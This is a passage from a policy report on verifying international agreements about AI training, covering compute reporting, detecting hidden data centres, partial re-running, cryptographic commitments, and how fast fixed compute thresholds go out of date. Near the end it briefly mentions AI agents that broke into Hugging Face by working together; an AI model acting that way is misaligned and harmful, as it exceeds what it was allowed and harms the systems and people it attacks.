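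These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries, so the conflict clearly mattered in some of the most expensive cases. But three chosen periods cannot show how often it prevented agreement elsewhere.

### What three levels of access would reveal

Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring, because readers can infer things the state did not mean to disclose. An AI agreement could call for just a notice of a run, a log of chip activity, or access to the model's weights (the parameters that training produces).

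| Access | How it helps to expose a false report | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bare notice: size range and rough dates | Hardly at all, unless others have evidence of their own | A sign that the developer works at this scale |
| Compute log: chips, hours, power and network traffic | Others can recalculate the total | Cluster size, efficiency and schedule |
| Model weights | Others can test the model and count its parameters | The model itself, if someone copies the weights |

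An agreement that relies on notices alone resembles Coe and Vaynman's agreement without inspections, and can work only if governments can already see most of what they need from outside. A log makes lying harder, but it also reveals how efficiently a developer uses its chips, which competitors would like to know.

Sharing a model's weights would be a poor way to let others check a report. The weights show how many parameters the model has, but not how much data the developer trained it on, so inspectors could not use them to determine how much compute the run used. A rival that copied the weights would also gain the capability that the other state had spent months and perhaps billions of dollars building.

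A duty to report training runs should need less monitoring than a cap on their size. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when everyone has some. Similarly, a hidden training run gives a state less of an advantage when its rivals are free to train models of the same size.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at data centres that belong to civilian companies and hold few other secrets. Most frontier training takes place in company data centres, although these also hold customers' data. Inspections will become harder to accept if armed forces move more of their work into the same buildings, which is a reason to agree on inspections early.

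### Checking a run that a state has declared

Erben and colleagues treat checks on a declared run separately from the search for undeclared ones, and each task needs its own methods.

The easiest way to check a declared figure is to compare the developer's hardware-based estimate with the one based on the model's size and training data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a breach.

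Officials can add a third estimate from electricity use. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example draw about 100 megawatts, so they use 240,000 megawatt-hours in 100 days. If the developer declared only 10²⁶ FLOP, the training run should have needed about 69,000 megawatt-hours at 40% utilisation. Officials would ask what the chips did with the rest of the electricity. This method works today, but the chips may have been doing other legitimate work, and a consistent set of false figures would pass the check.

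A cloud company's billing records provide a partial check on those figures, because they set an upper limit on the size of the run.

Partial re-running would give stronger evidence. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, along with the data, settings and random numbers it used. A verifier then repeats a few short segments of the run and compares each result with the next saved copy. If they match, the developer very probably trained the model as it said.

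Repeating 1% of the example run on 1,000 chips would take about 100 days, the same time as the original run. To get an answer within ten days, a verifier would need 10,000 chips or would have to repeat only 0.1% of the run.

To re-run segments of a training run, the verifier needs the developer's code and weights, so both sides have to trust the data centre that does it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this would be difficult and estimate that partial re-running will take one to five years to develop. They also point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Chips might perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a run that needs 10²⁵, so an agreement has to specify which figure developers should report.

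### Looking for runs that nobody declared

An undeclared run could take place in a known data centre or a hidden one. For known data centres, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends "compute accounting", which means showing that the chips were too busy with permitted work to have carried out another large run.

The 100,000 chips provide 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. An extra run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for at least 171 million chip-hours, or 71% of the total. If the state could reach 60% utilisation, the extra run would take only 46 million chip-hours, and inspectors would have to account for 81%.

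Re-running every job would be far too expensive, so inspectors would want simpler signs of what the chips are doing. Training a model tends to produce different patterns of power use and network traffic from answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could disguise these patterns at moderate cost. To make the method more reliable, they suggest giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector would record power use and network traffic while the chips did approved work, and would need to see the code again only if later readings differed.

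Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and slow links to the outside. It could still run a model that answers text questions, but it could not usefully take part in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. This approach relies on large runs needing fast links, but researchers are getting better at training across distant sites.

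To find hidden data centres, governments would start with the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so an agreement could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site, where inspectors would check its serial number. Chips already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, because it looked only for large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* offers a guess that about a million chips, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, would still have no known owner after a thorough search.

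Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. The last column of the table below assumes 40% utilisation.

| H100-class chips | Power | How visible the site is | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Hard to hide | 29 days |
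| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Usually visible, unless someone conceals it | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years |

A single site that is too small for satellites to recognise would therefore be too slow to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a threshold of 10²⁴, a site with 1,000 chips could complete a reportable run in a month. This is a reason to set a high threshold, but it would not hold if a state linked many small sites or concealed a large one. *How to Catch a GPU* accepts that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and its estimate of what satellites can find is based on a single analysis of public images.

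Electricity records are of limited help in finding a hidden site. A steady load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but it could equally come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The power company would also have to cooperate, which may be unlikely if its government is hiding the site.

People who work on a hidden run could reveal it, whatever its size. Suppose each independently has a 0.5% chance of speaking out in a given year. If 200 people know about the run, the chance that at least one of them speaks out that year is 63%, but with 20 people it is about 10%. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes are likely to work, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. EU law protects employees who report breaches of the AI Act, but an international body could not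 easily protect someone whose own government had ordered the secrecy.

### How much of this works today?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper without formal peer review, groups verification methods into six layers. The first uses security features inside the chips. The second and third attach outside devices to the chips, one to read the data that passes between them and the other to measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

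Each layer could in principle detect every kind of breach, so several weak layers might together be effective. If four layers each had a 30% chance of revealing a hidden run, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would reveal it with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. That would just exceed the 72% in the stricter example above. But failures may well be related, since a government that can silence its engineers can probably also mislead inspectors. A cheating state would also choose the kind of breach that others are least likely to detect, so it would build a hidden data centre if inspectors caught only 30% of those but 90% of false declarations.

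The times below are mostly Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024 of how long each method would take to get ready.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, with counts by inspectors | How many chips a known site holds | Works today, with access | Under 1 year |
| Jointly watched gates | Whether chips leave the site | Works today, with access | Under 2 years |
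| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Works today above about 10 megawatts; concealment is little studied | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any breach | Available today; assumes that someone will talk | Little preparation |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That a group is not part of a large run | Uses existing technology; assumes that large runs need fast links | Under 1 year |
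| Power and network readings matched to approved work | Whether the chips have changed tasks | Needs development | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs development | 2–4 years |
| Partial re-running | Whether a declared run took place as described | Needs development and a trusted data centre | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What the chips are computing | Needs development | 2–5 years |

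Two years later, the methods that needed development are still not ready. In 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* described the proposals for monitoring known chips as unfinished. The estimates also assume strong political support, which was largely missing.

Experts disagree most about secure hardware. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the most optimistic think rival states could have it in production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. The hardware has to resist tampering by a government that owns the building and can take the chips apart, and each side has to be sure the other has not built in a backdoor.

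The board considers a simpler system technically feasible. Developers would give notice before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute would check for that notice before providing a large cluster. The system could start without new chips, but it would provide little check on developers that own their data centres.

### Keeping secrets during the checks

Even if a secretariat doesn't share the exact figures, its staff could leak them. Coe and Vaynman warn that inspectors may include spies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live at the site and have limited contact with their home countries. A secretariat would also be an attractive target for hackers, so it should collect only what it needs. That is another reason to leave weights and training code with the developer.

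Reporting a run's size as a range hides less if the rest of the report is precise. Suppose a notice says only that a run will use between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, but also says that the run will occupy a 100-megawatt cluster for exactly 100 days. A rival can calculate that the run will probably use between 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The parties would also have to make the dates and the cluster's size vague. Even then, a rival could often estimate the cluster's size by satellite.

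Delaying publication of the exact figures makes them less useful to competitors. The compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. At that rate, a figure published a year late would describe a run about a quarter of the size of the newest ones. But the delay also prevents other states from using the figure to spot a problem during the run.

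A cryptographic commitment partly avoids this problem by letting a developer fix the contents of a report without revealing them. Before the run, the developer combines its full report with a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It sends the other states only the fingerprint. They cannot work backwards from it to the report, and the random number stops them from trying likely figures until one matches. If a dispute arises, the developer hands over the report and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the report is unchanged, since altering even one digit would produce a different fingerprint.

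Programmers have used hash functions for decades, so sealing a report with one needs no new technology. If the developer seals each entry separately, it can later reveal the number of chips without revealing anything about the training data. It also can't change the report after learning what inspectors know. But the report may have been false when the developer sealed it, and a state may refuse to open it. The agreement would have to specify who can demand that a report be opened and treat a refusal as a breach.

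Confidential computing goes further by letting a verifier run a test on data it never sees. Both sides approve the test program in advance, the chip keeps the inputs secret, and only the result comes out. For partial re-running, the result might be just whether the segments matched. The newest AI chips already have this feature, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand every government. For the most sensitive work, the board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

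### Is it impossible to verify China's commitments?

David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, said on Fox News in September 2026 that nobody could verify whether China was keeping any promise about AI. He contrasted this with the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

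If China refused all inspections, the United States could find many large data centres but could not tell what their chips were computing or rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips or more. The secure hardware needed to check these things does not exist yet. *How to Catch a GPU*, which is fairly optimistic about monitoring chips, does not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

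Sacks was talking about any commitment, but some are much easier to check than others. If China agreed to declare its clusters of more than 100,000 chips, American satellites could look for undeclared ones now. If China also allowed inspections, inspectors could start counting the chips at declared sites within about a year. A promise to train only safe models would be far harder to verify, because experts do not agree on how to test for safety.

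The Cold War comparison also supports his argument less than he suggests. The superpowers could not verify everything either. According to Coe and Vaynman, they mostly limited weapons they could count from outside, and accepted inspections in the few cases where the risk to other secrets seemed small. American and Chinese negotiators could likewise start with large clusters and runs, and leave out whatever they cannot check.

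Checks may not need to catch every breach. In the earlier game, where both states prefer mutual restraint, checks were good enough if they caught more than half of false reports. A state that would rather race ahead alone needs a stronger deterrent, and present methods may not detect a hidden run quickly enough to provide one. Satellites cannot show what each government wants, yet whether verification is good enough depends partly on that.

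China also has doubts. According to the Associated Press, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said that serious talks could begin only once the United States had shown that its safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. China would presumably allow American inspectors into its data centres only if Chinese inspectors could enter American ones, and US companies have at least as many secrets to protect.

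## How quickly does a fixed compute threshold go out of date?

A fixed threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, can become outdated in two ways. Developers may learn to build dangerous models with less compute, so that the most worrying runs fall below the threshold and go unreported. Or so many ordinary runs may exceed it that officials stop reading the reports closely. Both can happen at once. In 2028, for example, a secretariat might be filing dozens of reports on commercial chatbots while a small laboratory, with no duty to report, uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that can help design a pathogen.

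### When dangerous models slip below the threshold

Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so they can eventually train equally capable models below a fixed threshold. If the compute needed each year falls to a third of the previous year's level, then after two years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what once took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it falls to a sixth each year, that figure rises to 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

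A dangerous capability may first appear in a run R times the size of the threshold. If the compute needed for it then falls by a factor of g each year, developers can reach it without reporting after

ln R / ln g years.

The last column of the table uses R = 10, for a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | FLOP needed in two years to match today's 10²⁶ run | Time until today's 10²⁷ run takes only 10²⁶ |
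|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Chips are also getting cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. At MIRI's price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million today. If the compute needed for the same capability also falls 3-fold a year, an equally capable model would cost about $6.6 million in two years. It would cost about $1.6 million with a 6-fold yearly fall and about $16,000 with a 60-fold yearly fall. The last figure is so low that the 60-fold rate seems unlikely to continue for two years.

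### Why the estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated, from more than 200 results between 2012 and 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text, that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. That is a fall of almost 3-fold a year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was roughly five to fourteen months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. They measured only pre-training, so their figure leaves out the recent gains from post-training.

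Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer evidence. Any single test soon becomes too easy to separate good models from better ones, so they combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b,

where C is the score, F is the training compute, k is how strongly extra compute raises the score, and b is the quality of the methods. A family of models that share a recipe but differ in size reveals k. In three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

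This estimate is based on only twelve Llama models. The first family alone gives a 5-fold fall, the second 4-fold and the third 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. For each of several capability levels, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold a year when he averaged the results using his own subjective weights. Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

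Scher measured how fast other developers catch up once one developer has reached a capability. Those who follow know the capability is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's output. A developer trying to surpass every existing model has none of these advantages, so progress at the frontier may be slower. Scher included distilled models, but Ho, Denain and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because another model's compute had helped to produce them.

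How quickly later developers catch up using less compute matters most for missed models, because a threshold should cover the tenth developer to build a dangerous model as well as the first. But if a treaty added the teacher model's compute to the student's, as the EU does, fewer distilled models would fall below the threshold, and Scher's rates would overstate how quickly it goes out of date.

Scher's rates are also sensitive to a few models. Rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year. One critic replying to Scher's post suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, distorted the result because their developers used unusually large amounts of compute for the models' capabilities. Without them, the average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic also pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to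 do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

Scher also compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series. The newer one came out 7.5 months after the older one and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 40-fold a year, although the newer model used many more tokens to answer each question.

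Better algorithms may explain less of this than the term "algorithmic progress" suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10-fold a year, the gain over that period would be about a million-fold, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Much of the gain probably came from better training data, including text written by other models.

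Some algorithmic progress may also come from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the reduction would exceed 20,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this change accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured at 2023 levels of compute.

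If this result is right, progress comes in jumps, and small developers benefit less from it than large ones. A threshold might then remain useful for years and suddenly go out of date when a new design appears. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁶ at which a treaty might set its threshold, so the result is weak evidence about frontier runs.

Epoch AI's article gives a guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. A capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would stay above 10²⁶ for more than three years at the slowest rate in that interval, and for seven months at the fastest. Negotiators would have to choose a threshold without knowing which rate is closer to the truth.

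Models would keep improving even if nobody trained above the threshold. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues use, the best models gain about 0.55 points a year, and better methods would still add about 0.3 points a year if compute stopped growing. Over half of the usual yearly improvement could therefore happen in runs that no state had to report. The underlying estimate is uncertain, so this share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

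### How many runs would states have to report?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will pass various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They start by estimating that the total compute available for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of estimates from two sources, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the first given three times as much weight. They assume that developers spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

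Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 37% of all the training compute in their data. Gemini Ultra and the models within a factor of ten of its size together took 90%. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the share that goes to the largest model. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the 90% interval.

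| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

For 2020–2023, every actual count fell inside the method's 90% interval. The model was built with data from the same years, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test on other years would be.

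Later counts are a better test of the forecasts, but they cover only a few months. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, whose newest entries date from about mid-2025, lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and mentions 22 more that might be. Thirty-three is about halfway between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

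The supply of chips has also grown roughly as expected. The source that Kumar and Manning trusted most assumed the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That supports the first step of the forecast but does not show how many large models developers have trained with those chips.

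Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by 2030. The central 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on the same database. That database includes only notable models, such as those that are well known, widely used or expensive, so both forecasts are probably too low. Neither covers models that developers never reveal, which are the most important ones for a reporting agreement to include.

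These numbers are manageable if the agreement only requires reports. The medians imply about 34 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028, or about three a month. The small United Nations office that handles reports on biological laboratories received 113 in 2024. Even if the number of runs were five times the forecast, a secretariat would have to read about one report every two days. The same number would be a serious burden if each report led to an audit or a long series of safety tests.

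The larger problem is that a report would no longer reliably indicate that a model is near the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect only about 15 models released in 2028 to use at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest model up to that point. More than half of the new reports at 10²⁶ FLOP would then concern models well behind the frontier. A threshold that moved with the largest run would avoid this, covering a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

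### What a total of training FLOP leaves out

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many tasks, such as coding and search. A threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

The explanation is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Until about September 2024, most language models took 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total. Even a rule that counts all the compute, including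 post-training, would rank the second run far below the first.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could expand this kind of post-training 10-fold every four months. At that pace, a stage that took 1% as much compute as pre-training would catch up with it in eight months, and total compute would start rising again.

Totals for single runs also leave out experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run for GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. A government that saw only the size of final runs might have thought OpenAI was slowing down.

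Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out that extra compute for each answer can also make up for a smaller training run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes a limit to this, since giving 100,000 times the normal compute to a model as old as GPT-4 might waste most of the extra. But a threshold that included this compute would also depend on how people used the model, so the same model could be below the threshold at one company and above it at another.

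Distillation also lowers the total. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that learned from a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the compute. A treaty can add the larger model's compute to the total if the same developer trained both. But a developer that collected answers from a rival's model may not know how much compute that model took, and it has little reason to admit using them.

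Finally, the compute used to train a model is the same whether a developer runs one copy or ten thousand. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together, and nobody could have predicted their number from training compute. *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Groups of agents can therefore become much larger without any new training run.

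Outsiders have trouble measuring how much the link between training compute and capability has weakened, because developers of closed models seldom publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes none from 2026, so it cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September of that year, took more compute to train than GPT-4.5. The list also gives no figure for some leading models of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI usually estimates a closed model's training compute from its test scores, but this does not work for models that also use a lot of compute to answer.

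Where the method works, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so an average error in either direction would put the true figure at 2.9 × 10²⁵ or 1.4 × 10²⁶. An outsider could not tell whether a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered the model. With truthful reports, a treaty body could answer such questions and would have much better evidence on whether its threshold still made sense.

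### Is a rough filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks fixed compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Her reason, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". The GPT-5 case, which came after her paper, supports her view of that relationship.

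Heim and Koessler agree that compute thresholds are imperfect, but defend them as one tool among several. They would use compute as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look. They consider it misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds would be better, because regulators can use both. Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, also see compute as a first filter, which regulators can apply before there is a model to test.

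This reply deals well with unnecessary reports, because an official can set aside a report on an ordinary run after a few minutes. It deals less well with missing reports, because a run that the filter leaves out never reaches the later tests that could correct the mistake. Hooker's objection therefore still mostly holds wherever small runs can produce dangerous models.

How much this matters depends on who reaches a dangerous capability first. If developers with very large runs usually get there first, other states will get a report on the first such model and miss only the later ones that match it with less compute. They could use the time in between to prepare, but that time may be short. *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. This shows how quickly a capability can spread, though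 not how much compute the downloadable models took to train.

Heim and Koessler also see promise in "effective compute", which multiplies the FLOP in a run by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. This would correct for better methods if governments could agree on the gain. After two years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would count as 9 × 10²⁶ under the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress and as 3.6 × 10²⁷ under the 2025 one, so two governments could each rely on a serious study and get results that differ by a factor of four.

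### What an old threshold can still show

A fixed threshold remains useful for finding the largest projects. As long as the largest runs stay above 10²⁶ FLOP, each one has to be reported, even if many smaller runs are too. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has three models above 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028, so the threshold would be less than a hundredth of the largest run. Governments would still learn which countries were training at that scale, roughly when, and whether someone had started a much larger run than before. This is the information a state needs if its main worry is that a rival will suddenly race ahead.

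An unchanged threshold also lets states compare reports from different years. If a country reported four runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027 and twelve in 2028, other states would know that it was carrying out more large projects. They could not draw that conclusion if the threshold had changed between the two reports.

A fixed compute threshold is much less suitable as a trigger for expensive duties or as a cap. Auditors would spend a growing share of their time on ordinary models, while developers below the threshold built what had recently been possible only above it. Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a capability that first appeared at ten times the threshold would be achievable below it within about two years, and perhaps within seven months.

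Governments could also infer less from a missing report as the threshold aged. In the first year, a truthful statement that no run above 10²⁶ FLOP was under way would be fairly good evidence that a country was not training a frontier model. A few years later, the same statement would rule out only a very large project, and the country might be training a dangerous model with far less compute.

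## How can the rules change without losing the predictability that made them worth joining?

A treaty could keep its reporting threshold up to date by letting a committee change it. A government that joins when the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP knows roughly which of its developers will have to report. But if the committee later lowers the threshold to 10²⁴, the government may also have to report projects at universities and start-ups, or a small military training run that it never meant to disclose. A fixed threshold would avoid this but would become outdated as the technology changes.

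States could try to keep the rules both adaptable and predictable by fixing the procedure for changing the reporting threshold instead of the threshold itself. They would agree at the start who may change it, by what vote, how far and how fast. Several treaties already work this way, and their record suggests that a procedure can replace a fixed number if the limits on change are also fixed.

### Deciding before or after the run

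Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before people act, as in "report every run above 10²⁶ FLOP". A standard, such as "report every run that could produce a dangerous model", gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or another body judges what someone did. Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply, so the choice depends partly on how many cases the law will cover.

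Suppose a rule takes 20 units of effort to negotiate and 0.1 to apply to each run. A standard takes 5 to negotiate and 1 to apply, because officials have to argue about each run. The rule takes less total effort once there have been 17 runs. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 34 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028, so the rule would reach that point in about six months. Even if states renegotiated the rule's number every year, the rule would take 23.4 units in 2028 and the standard 34.

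Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what a law intends when they can easily work out in advance how it applies to them. Between states, a standard has the further problem that there may be no judge both sides accept. If American officials thought a Chinese run could produce a dangerous model and Chinese officials disagreed, nobody could settle the matter. Both sides could at least calculate the size of a run by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran.

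Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. A treaty could set one threshold for most runs and a lower one for runs that use biological data, as the Biden order did, and still be a rule. Drafters can therefore correct a badly fitting rule by adding detail instead of replacing it with a vague standard.

A threshold that a committee can revise has features of both a rule and a standard. It works as a rule for a developer planning a run next month, because the number is already settled, but it is closer to a standard for a government deciding whether to join for ten years, because nobody knows what the number will be in year eight. Revision therefore reduces predictability a little for developers and a good deal more for governments.

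### Three triggers over three years

States could also write a formula into the treaty, so that the threshold changes without a vote. The table compares a fixed threshold with two formulas. One divides the threshold by three each year to match the slowest central estimate of algorithmic progress. The other sets it at 10% of the largest run's compute, which is assumed to start at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grow fivefold a year.

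| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Fixed trigger | Lowered threefold a year | 10% of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.25 × 10²⁷ |

The lowered trigger keeps the capability of the weakest reportable model roughly constant. If a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, it will take about 7.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and the developer will still have to report the run. But a run at the trigger would then cost about $3.7 million at MIRI's price for computing, so many more organisations could afford one.

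The 10% trigger keeps the number of reported models roughly constant, at about 15 a year by Kumar and Manning's forecast, but lets the capability of unreported models rise. In year 3, states would not have to report a run just below the trigger, even though it would be as capable as a run of 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP using today's methods, more than 300 times the size of today's largest.

The lowered trigger would fall over time, while the 10% trigger would rise. Today the lowered trigger is twice as high as the 10% trigger, but in three years the 10% trigger would be about 1,700 times higher. States that mainly fear a rival suddenly pulling ahead would want the 10% trigger, because it identifies the leaders, while those that mainly fear the spread of dangerous capabilities would want the lowered one. Negotiators can't choose between the formulas on technical grounds until they agree which of these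 concerns the reports are meant to address.

The formulas also differ in how much a state knows about future triggers when it joins. With the lowered trigger, it knows the figure for every future year, although that figure will be too high if methods improve faster than threefold a year. With the 10% trigger, next year's figure depends on what the leading developer does, and someone could manipulate it. For example, if the state with the largest run declared 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶, the trigger would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and no other state would have anything to report.

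A secretariat could limit this problem by setting each year's trigger from the largest run it had checked the year before, so developers would know the trigger before the year began. If the largest run grew fivefold in a year, the trigger would be 2% of the current largest run instead of 10%, and more runs would qualify.

A treaty could use both formulas by requiring full reports above the 10% trigger and a two-line notice above the lowered one. Governments could then identify the leaders and still keep some record of smaller runs, but only if they could find the many small developers who owed a notice.

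### How naval limits redirected competition

A fixed number can also change what people build. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could have. The naval powers soon began building cruisers up to those limits. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop this, and the powers did not agree on a cap until they met in London in 1930.

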